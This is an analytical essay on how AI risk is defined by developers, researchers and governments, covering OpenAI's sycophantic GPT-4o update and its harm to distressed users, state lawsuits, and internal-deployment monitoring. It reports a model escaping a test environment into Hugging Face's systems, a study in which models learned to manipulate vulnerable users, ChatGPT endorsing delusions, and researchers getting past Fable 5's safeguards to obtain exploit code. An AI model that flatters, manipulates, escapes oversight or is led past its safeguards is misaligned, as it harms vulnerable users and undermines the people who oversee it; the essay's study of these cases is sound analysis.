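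A fake video of a US congressman endorsing a Taiwanese political party easily meets those conditions. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system may never learn that software made the decision. If journalists reported one fraud in 20 but only one wrongful rejection in 200, a thousand cases of each would appear in the database as 50 frauds and 5 rejections. Newspapers favor homicide over disease, so a record of deaths based on their coverage would be similarly skewed.

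Slow harms are especially likely to be missing from incident records. Rao and colleagues note that damage to jobs, equality or the environment takes longer to appear and is harder to trace to one system. They therefore treat the gap between researchers' interest in social and economic harm (18 percent) and its share of incidents (4 percent) as foresight rather than error. They may be right, but anyone could make the same argument about a risk that is missing from the record, so it needs separate evidence that the harm is coming.

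Incident counts also don't measure severity. A warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers counts as one incident, and so does a Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll.

An incident database cannot contain a catastrophe that has not happened. Biological weapons could be absent from the record because the danger is remote, because safeguards have worked, or because the models were not yet good enough. The record therefore can't show that frontier developers are wrong to concentrate on such weapons. It can show that some harms are already common enough to reach the newspapers, and that a list of risks without them is incomplete.

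Companies could produce a better record because they hold logs of what people ask their models and how the models respond. Outside researchers have to work from press reports and a few old collections of chats. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving accredited researchers access to such logs, with privacy protections and some legal immunity for companies that share them. The logs would have gaps too, since the victim of a scam usually isn't the person using the model.

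### What companies and universities study

Published research can also reveal omissions, and it lets us compare people who sell AI with people who don't. Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities.

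Companies concentrated on work done before a model's release, mainly testing it and making it behave as intended, while research on ethics and bias had largely become the concern of academics. Oddly, bias is the risk that developers on Hugging Face mention most. But "developer" covers people in quite different positions, from a student who uploads a speech recognizer to a company that sells a chatbot to millions.

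Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers, safety-related or not, for keywords connected with harm after release, such as misinformation, medical use, persuasion and copyright. They found 67 relevant papers out of 1,527 from the companies (4 percent) and 217 out of 3,578 from the universities (6 percent), after dividing the credit for papers with authors from several institutions.

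Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that directs attention to unlikely but catastrophic futures. A company has an obvious reason not to publish proof that its product harms people, but universities don't sell chatbots and their share is only two percentage points higher. The comparison is more revealing when it accounts for each group's total output, so the table gives the number of papers on each topic per 1,000 papers on generative AI, calculated from the counts that Strauss and colleagues report.

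| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies and universities are about level on copyright, auditing and the ways a chatbot might manipulate its users or flatter them at the expense of the truth (sycophancy), and both publish very little on these topics. If companies simply avoided embarrassing subjects, they should be furthest behind here. Instead, they are behind on medicine, finance and misinformation, where universities have hospitals, business schools and communication departments to work with. They are well ahead on accuracy, which customers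 want. This lead fits a commercial explanation, but one in which profit encourages research on some topics more than it discourages research on others.

There are too few papers to settle the matter. The companies' figure for behaviour comes from six, and a keyword search can include irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. A paper on predicting share prices would count under "finance", and Strauss and colleagues themselves classified only 18 percent of the finance papers under safety and reliability. A paper on people who grow emotionally dependent on a chatbot might use none of the search terms. Companies may also do this research without publishing it.

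Universities and companies can also neglect the same risk for different reasons. University researchers often can't study a deployed system because they have no access to its logs. Companies have the logs, but lawsuits give them a reason to keep the findings private. Opening the data to universities would test the commercial explanation. If university research on harm after release then grew quickly while company research did not, missing data would explain the universities' neglect, and incentives would become a more likely explanation for the companies' neglect.

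Strauss and colleagues work for the AI Disclosures Project, and their main recommendation is more disclosure. Critics of the companies also tend to find the problem their organization exists to solve, though that is no reason to dismiss these counts.

### The developer as a source of risk

In safety frameworks, the danger usually comes from an outsider who misuses a model or from the model itself. A developer's own leaders could also misuse it. An executive might use an unreleased model to spy on competitors or influence an election. If the company's engineers could switch off the safeguards, the executive would not need to get around them.

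The definition of loss of control doesn't cover this case, because a model that does what the chief executive orders is under control, however harmful the order. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation fits better, because it refers to election interference without specifying who is behind it. But OpenAI prefers to defend against it by monitoring models after deployment, which mostly means monitoring customers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly notes that the 2025 text called for misuse safeguards at a high level of biological capability only when the company deployed a model externally.

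When AI developers leave out the risk of misuse by their own leaders, the reason is more likely a lack of accountability than a lack of skill. The employees who write a company's risk framework answer to those leaders, and nobody outside the company requires them to include this risk. Banks have long had to guard against fraud by their own managers, and the precautions are well known.

Some frameworks include checks on leaders, but as compliance measures rather than as a category of risk. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let staff report violations anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, and sent complaints about that executive to the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, also received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no other company with a clear oversight body of this kind. OpenAI has a safety advisory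 group, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Concentration of power is harder still to fit into a framework. It could result from a crime, such as an AI-assisted coup, or from ordinary success, if one company's models did so much of the world's work that governments could not risk opposing it. In the MIT repository, the centralization of power and unfair distribution of benefits accounts for 4 percent of researchers' risks. Rao and colleagues found that such social and economic dangers each made up between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of developers' mentions. The low figure is unsurprising for Hugging Face as a whole, since a student with a speech recognizer has no reason to worry about gaining that kind of power,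 but it is weak evidence about the few companies for which the question is serious.

Frontier developers have been more willing to name the risks of models that only their own staff use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing, then showed that a model can harm outsiders before it is released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

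OpenAI had recognized some internal risk before the breach but misjudged which models posed it. It was already monitoring its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

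As part of the correction, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began to inspect the internal activity of its more capable models at every token during training and tests that involve tools, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting anything worrying. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company that cared only about appearances could have chosen measures that took less time and computing power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release.

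These measures are still designed to detect a misbehaving model. When the monitors detect a serious violation, they alert the company's safety, security and research teams. That is the right arrangement if a model is trying to escape, but it would do much less against an executive who had authorized the activity, since those teams answer to the same management.

The law has started to regulate what AI companies do internally. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers internal deployment as well as public release. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In Europe, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

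Neither arrangement has led OpenAI to name its own leadership as a threat. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm broadly enough to include harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a disaster that an executive caused with an internal model could qualify. But OpenAI doesn't mention this case in the four risk categories it derives from the definition. And the framework's numerical thresholds for severe harm apply to a single incident, so a company that gained power gradually and legally might never reach them.

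### The case for a short list

Developers can answer that they keep their lists short on purpose. OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" when it announced the 2025 revision, and it leaves less severe harms to its other safety work. Google DeepMind likewise says its framework complements Google's existing responsibility and safety practices. A framework that covered every possible harm might draw attention away from the few that could kill thousands of people. Engineers also cannot tell when a model has crossed a threshold if nobody can measure the danger.

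The scores partly support this reply. Google DeepMind's list of risks was the most complete of the twelve, but its framework scored 20 percent overall. OpenAI's framework left out manipulation and scored 33 percent. Naming more risks did not go along with firmer commitments to deal with them. OpenAI's nearly empty entry on manipulation also shows that listing a risk can add little.

But OpenAI's five conditions also make it easy to miss dangers. If the company's reviewers judged each condition correctly nine times out of ten, and their mistakes were independent, a danger that met all five conditions would get onto the list only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). One that failed just one condition would get on about 7 percent of the time. The test is much better at avoiding false alarms than omissions, which is a strange balance for a document about catastrophes. Requiring a danger to be measurable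 could also trap a company in the loop that kept fire out of the nuclear planners' estimates.

Where a risk goes when it leaves the framework also matters, because crossing one of the framework's thresholds can delay a model. When OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, it required its strictest security for work on the model, and many of Astra's training and testing jobs stopped until they met the new standard. A rule against using ChatGPT for political campaigning triggers no comparable restrictions before release. OpenAI may be right that monitoring suits persuasion better than testing does, but moving persuasion out of the framework also removed a chance to stop a model before release.

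Outsiders could judge the developers' reply more easily if each framework stated which condition for inclusion each excluded risk failed to meet and which other policy covered it. Cohere, which had the lowest overall score, did part of this by explaining why it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models. It said that research on how likely they are to cause harm is still immature and often lacks a clear threat model. Other experts may think that a poor reason to set aside a nuclear risk, but they can dispute it because Cohere stated it.

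## How did harm to distressed chatbot users escape the developers' threat models?

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks. That month it also released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. Before and after the update, some people in distress talked to ChatGPT for hours a day while it endorsed their delusions or discussed suicide with them. No tracked category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered this harm, and the tests that could block a release barely addressed it.

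### The April update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, the company scores them with *reward signals* (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the update to GPT-4o, then the default model, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that this and other changes had together weakened the company's main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

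A modest increase in the weight of users' ratings can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal rates the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer does, at 0.72 to 0.68.

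None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Its automated tests covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although some covered questions about suicide and health. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it looked at how a small number of users rated and used the new version.

Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said that it felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update, known internally as HH,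 was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the concern never reached the formal review, but the second suggests that staff understood the problem better than the first does.

OpenAI went ahead with the new version because people in the A/B test liked it. Four employees told the *Times* that these users were also more likely to come back daily, which the product team treated as an important measure of success. The company later said the launch was "the wrong call".

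OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately, and by Monday the company was restoring the previous version, from late March. That version was sycophantic too, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to it anyway because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the flattery.

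### How the harm acquired a name

In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

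OpenAI changed its description of the problem within three days. On April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* treated it mainly as a fault in the chatbot's default personality that could make people uncomfortable or distressed. On May 2, the company called it a possible safety concern and mentioned mental health and "emotional over-reliance". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

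Meanwhile, the journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who in March began talking to ChatGPT about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August 2025, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November the company faced five wrongful-death suits.

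On October 27, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how many users showed signs of trouble. One category, *emotional reliance*, covers exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. The last two columns show how often two versions of GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer on OpenAI's own sets of difficult conversations.

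| Sign | Weekly users | People a week | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, false positives alone would amount to 0.05 percent of users, most of the estimate for psychosis and mania. A detector that missed many cases would make the estimate too low. The figures also count people who showed signs of trouble, whatever the cause, so they do not measure how many people ChatGPT made worse.

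OpenAI had tested for suicide and self-harm for years, and the August model scored best in those categories. In October the company added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. The gap in scores suggests that its engineers had worked hardest on the danger they already measured. The comparison is rough because the company built the tests from cases its models handled badly, and some sets may be harder than others. Clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the October model than from GPT-4o.

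In December 2025 a group of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They took part of their definition of sycophancy, including the phrases "validating doubts" and "fueling anger", almost word for word from OpenAI's account of the April update. They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release and to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions.

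### What the states allege

Florida became the first state to sue, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI, and Altman personally, of unfair and deceptive trade practices. It alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's 2024 launch to beat Google by a day, cutting months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic in order to prolong conversations, which supply training data and sell subscriptions.

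These claims are for a court to test. To support one of them, the complaint says Raine used GPT-4o and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the admission concerned the late April update and Raine had died by the middle of that month. Altman's remark about earlier updates would have been better evidence, since it covers the March version that Raine could have used.

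Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had also signed the December letter, which described how user feedback could make a model sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". Six months later the state called the same behaviour "purposeful". In Deborah Stone's terms, the account of the cause had changed from inadvertent to intentional. The change was partly one of emphasis, since the letter had already called such outputs manipulative "dark patterns", but a prosecutor seeking penalties also has more reason to assign blame than one asking for safeguards.

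Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on September 28 (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. These eight states allege that ChatGPT builds trust by imitating compassion, then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some people to hurt themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the states rely on consumer protection law, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product's safety.

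The states also cite the dangers that frontier developers usually name. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some states want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

OpenAI answered that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate it. The states replied that the current version may be no safer. The watchdog group Common Sense Media had just reported that some of the new protections did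 not work as intended.

### Who had seen it coming

Staff at OpenAI encountered a version of the problem in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Replika, an app that lets people create a chatbot friend, ran on OpenAI's technology, and distressed users were writing on forums that they needed their chatbots to help them manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether to allow such apps. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told the *Times* that some harm to users had been foreseen.

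Researchers elsewhere described parts of the same danger. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, includes an invented exchange in which an anxious person asks for therapy or a friend and the chatbot poses as a qualified therapist. The paper classed overreliance as an "anticipated risk" and said that its likelihood needed more study. Evidence soon followed when Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum and found patterns of emotional dependence, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

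The closest warning about the training method appeared in November 2024, five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to manipulate those users and behave properly with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect.

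Williams and Carroll, who worked at the research programme MATS and the University of California, Berkeley, could study the mechanism without having real users. The forum researchers could read about dependence but could not see how companies trained the models. OpenAI could see both the training and the conversations, though different teams handled them.

### Which explanation fits?

OpenAI already had data it could search for signs of this harm. Its investigators were examining conversations for other kinds of abuse, and its October estimates came from the same sort of material. It had also studied the subject directly with researchers from MIT, publishing the results in spring 2025, around the time of the update. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) covers more than 3 million conversations, a survey of over 4,000 users and a month-long trial with about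 1,000 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, although loneliness may also lead people to use ChatGPT more.

The company lacked a release test that could detect rare harm. Suppose it had tried the update on 100,000 people. At the rates it later published, about 70 of them would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 150 signs of heightened attachment. If all 220 had disliked the new version, overall approval would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points, which a slight improvement for everyone else would hide. Many of the 220 might have approved of it, because people have little reason to press the thumbs-down button when a chatbot is flattering them into a delusion.

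A second possibility is that OpenAI knew about the risk and correctly judged it to be small for each user. Its later percentages are small, and Altman said serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that this may understate the danger, since studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

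This explanation also requires somebody to have estimated the risk before the release, and no published document shows that anyone did. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) comes closest. It reports that some early testers used language such as "This is our last day together", says that these cases "appear benign", and calls for more research. That assessment was reasonable for a few testers in 2024, but it could not justify a decision about 500 million weekly users a year later. A low rate per user can also add up to a large harm. If one in a thousand of the 560,000 people in the first row of the table became gravely ill because of ChatGPT each week, and they were different people each time, more than 29,000 people would become ill in a year, well into the range that the *Preparedness Framework* counts as severe.

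One possible explanation is that OpenAI lacked a category for this harm. This fits the documents well if "category" means something that can stop a launch. The system card has a section on "emotional reliance", and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. However, the card lists emotional reliance among societal impacts for further study, and OpenAI admitted that its research on the subject had not become part of its pre-release checks. The safety tests mostly assumed an attacker who wants something forbidden from the model. A lonely person who wants reassurance doesn't fit that assumption, and a model that gives it is doing what its training rewarded. The testers' unease therefore counted as a matter of taste, because no failed test supported it.

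It leaves open why the company had given the category so little power, and incentives matter here. If they shaped the decision, we would expect the company to override warnings that conflicted with usage, and safety measures to come under pressure when usage suffered. OpenAI released HH despite warnings because users liked it. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, and in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

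Profit alone does not explain everything. OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy nearly four months before the Raine suit, and it released the less flattering GPT-5 despite the risk of losing users. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a commercial developer could measure the problem, although Anthropic had no public chatbot to protect at the time.

Some of the pressure to restore the old behaviour came from the people most attached to it. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests against GPT-4o's removal, users describe losing a friend who had supported them. They saw the removal itself as the harm. OpenAI's tests would count some of the same attachment as a warning sign. Neither the protests nor the tests can show how many of these people were better off with the model.

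The evidence supports the view that OpenAI rewarded approval and return visits and gave nobody a test strong enough to override those measures. It does not yet support Florida's claim that OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT sycophantic. The full A/B results and the Slack channel messages would help settle whether it did, because they would show what the people who approved HH knew about why users kept coming back.

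## How do governments define AI risk according to their own duties?

The states that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT called it a deceptive product, partly because their attorneys general enforce consumer protection law. Among other public bodies, the European Union can keep a product off its market, and the US Commerce Department decides which technologies can be exported. If public bodies define AI risk according to their duties, a market regulator would name harms from products, a security agency would name threats from adversaries, and a ruling party would add threats to its own political order. Official lists mostly follow this pattern, but several also include loss of control over AI, which fits none of these roles well.

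### Products and adversaries

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by what people use them for. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, describe its four tiers. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Systems for critical areas such as healthcare and transport must pass an assessment before sale. Chatbots fall in the "limited risk" tier, and companies that offer them must tell users they are dealing with a machine. All other systems face minimal requirements.

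Tomić and Štimac argue that the EU AI Act's definition of AI mainly establishes what the EU may regulate and doesn't identify which parts of a system cause problems. They also warn that the focus on high-risk uses could leave lower tiers under-regulated. For example, a lonely user may come to depend on a companion chatbot over months of conversation, but the company meets the main duty of the chatbot's tier by saying on the first screen that it is an AI. The Act's ban on some kinds of manipulation would cover only extreme cases.

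The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules. The code of practice that helps developers comply with those rules names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. This list looks more like a lab's safety framework than a list of product defects. OpenAI was tracking weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion in 2023, before the code existed, so the code's drafters may have taken some of their categories from the companies it would cover.

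The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

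Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the announcement changed what the public could expect of the institute more than what its staff did. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The department did divide the work, but a scheme that supports people who develop remedies for bias is no substitute for a body that tests the leading models for it.

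The US followed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI must focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI. A focus on demonstrable risks could exclude the same dangers as OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, CAISI has to promote an industry as well as look for its hazards, and its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

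British ministers had moved bias out of their institute's remit, but the White House redefined it as political slant and addressed it through government purchasing. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a further order, deals with frontier models. Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. The order tells agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days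 before they release it to other trusted partners. The order describes this access as voluntary and states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing.

Under that definition, a model that excelled at designing biological viruses but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The NSA specializes in computer security, and the threshold measures capabilities the agency knows how to test. Officials reportedly finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether it covers other dangers.

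### Loss of control in Chinese documents

China's rules count threats to political order among the risks of AI. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. But the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, also warns that people could lose control of AI.

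*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group of writers mostly from Chinese institutions. The report describes five areas of risk: crime and misuse, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on society and thought, and catastrophe, which includes loss of control, deception and models that copy themselves. It treats the first three as the most pressing because they already cause considerable harm. The report does not represent any government's position, and it leaves out military uses.

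Shared expertise is a more useful explanation for why the Chinese framework includes loss of control than the party's desire for control, which could explain almost any item on a Chinese list and so doesn't help test whether duties shape definitions. Zeng works in Beijing and Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge, and the contributors to their 2026 report included two people from SaferAI, the French non-profit that scored developers' frameworks. The report is evidence of contact between experts, but it came too late to influence the Chinese framework and doesn't explain how loss of control got into the official text. When Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves", he cited an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Officials with very different duties may have listened to some of the same scientists.

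UK AISI doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. Its listed research topics include whether models behave as intended, how to oversee those that don't, and how society can adapt as AI spreads. None of these requires an adversary. Scientists who studied such subjects before the institute was renamed in February 2025 could continue afterward, so their skills may explain the list better than the word "security" does.

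| Body or document | Names | Leaves out | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Threats to safety and rights, by use; systemic risks from the largest models | Military and national security uses | Companies comply; national authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce |
| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | Bias, freedom of speech | The institute researches; other officials handle bias |
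| CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; adversaries' AI | Harm to consumers, effects on jobs | Developers agree to testing voluntarily |
| US order of June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Dangers unrelated to computer security | The NSA's director sets the threshold; developers offer access |
| World Internet Conference report (unofficial) | Crime, false information, critical systems, social effects, catastrophe | Military uses | Each organization, according to what it controls |

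### What US state committees discussed

American states run schools, police forces and benefit offices but have no foreign intelligence services, so their view of AI should differ from the federal government's. By the time of *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), 31 states had set up committees on AI and 18 had published reports. The paper compares all 18 reports with the 65 documents in the March 2025 version of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

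One researcher, in discussion with the others, assigned every risk in the state reports to one or more of the repository's 24 categories. A passing mention counted as much as a chapter. A chi-squared test then compared how the two sets of documents spread their attention. If *O* is the observed number of documents of one kind that mention a risk, and *E* is the number expected if both kinds distributed their mentions in the same proportions, the statistic is

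χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*.

The result was 40.04, with a *p*-value of 0.015, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15 times in 1,000.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
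| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

Migineishvili and colleagues identify the last five rows as significantly different. However, their cutoff was lenient enough to flag about four or five of the 24 categories by chance, even if the two kinds of document didn't differ. Most of the individual gaps therefore need more evidence, except the one in the bottom row. If state reports and research documents were equally likely to mention AI pursuing its own goals, the chance that all 31 mentions would come from the research documents would be less than 1 in 10,000.

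It is less clear whose view the 48 percent represents. Migineishvili and colleagues use the repository to stand for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and are affected by them, but they acknowledge that it also draws on AI ethics, fairness and technology governance. The repository's compilers chose documents because they classify AI risks, whereas a state committee might spend most of its report on jobs or public services. State reports would therefore be expected to mention every category of risk less often. Even so, they mention several risks slightly more often than the research documents do, and unequal performance and lack of transparency much more often.

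The risks of bias and unexplainable decisions fit the states' duties. An agency that buys software to screen benefit claims could face complaints if the software fails for one group of residents, and officials need to be able to explain its decisions. Eleven of the 18 committees aimed to promote economic growth and ten to improve government operations. Their reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and mentioned no risks for agriculture.

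The committees' choice of witnesses may also have affected which risks they named. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. But the presence of industry witnesses doesn't easily explain why the committees didn't mention the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, since several leading developers had been warning about it for years.

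Duties also can't fully explain which AI risks governments name. In October 2026 Idaho's lawyers warned a court of civilizational collapse, although the state had gained no new duty to prevent it. Most of the committee reports date from 2023 to 2025, before models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. States can evidently name such a danger once events make it hard to ignore.

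### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 two parties looked at the same test result and disagreed about what the danger was. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

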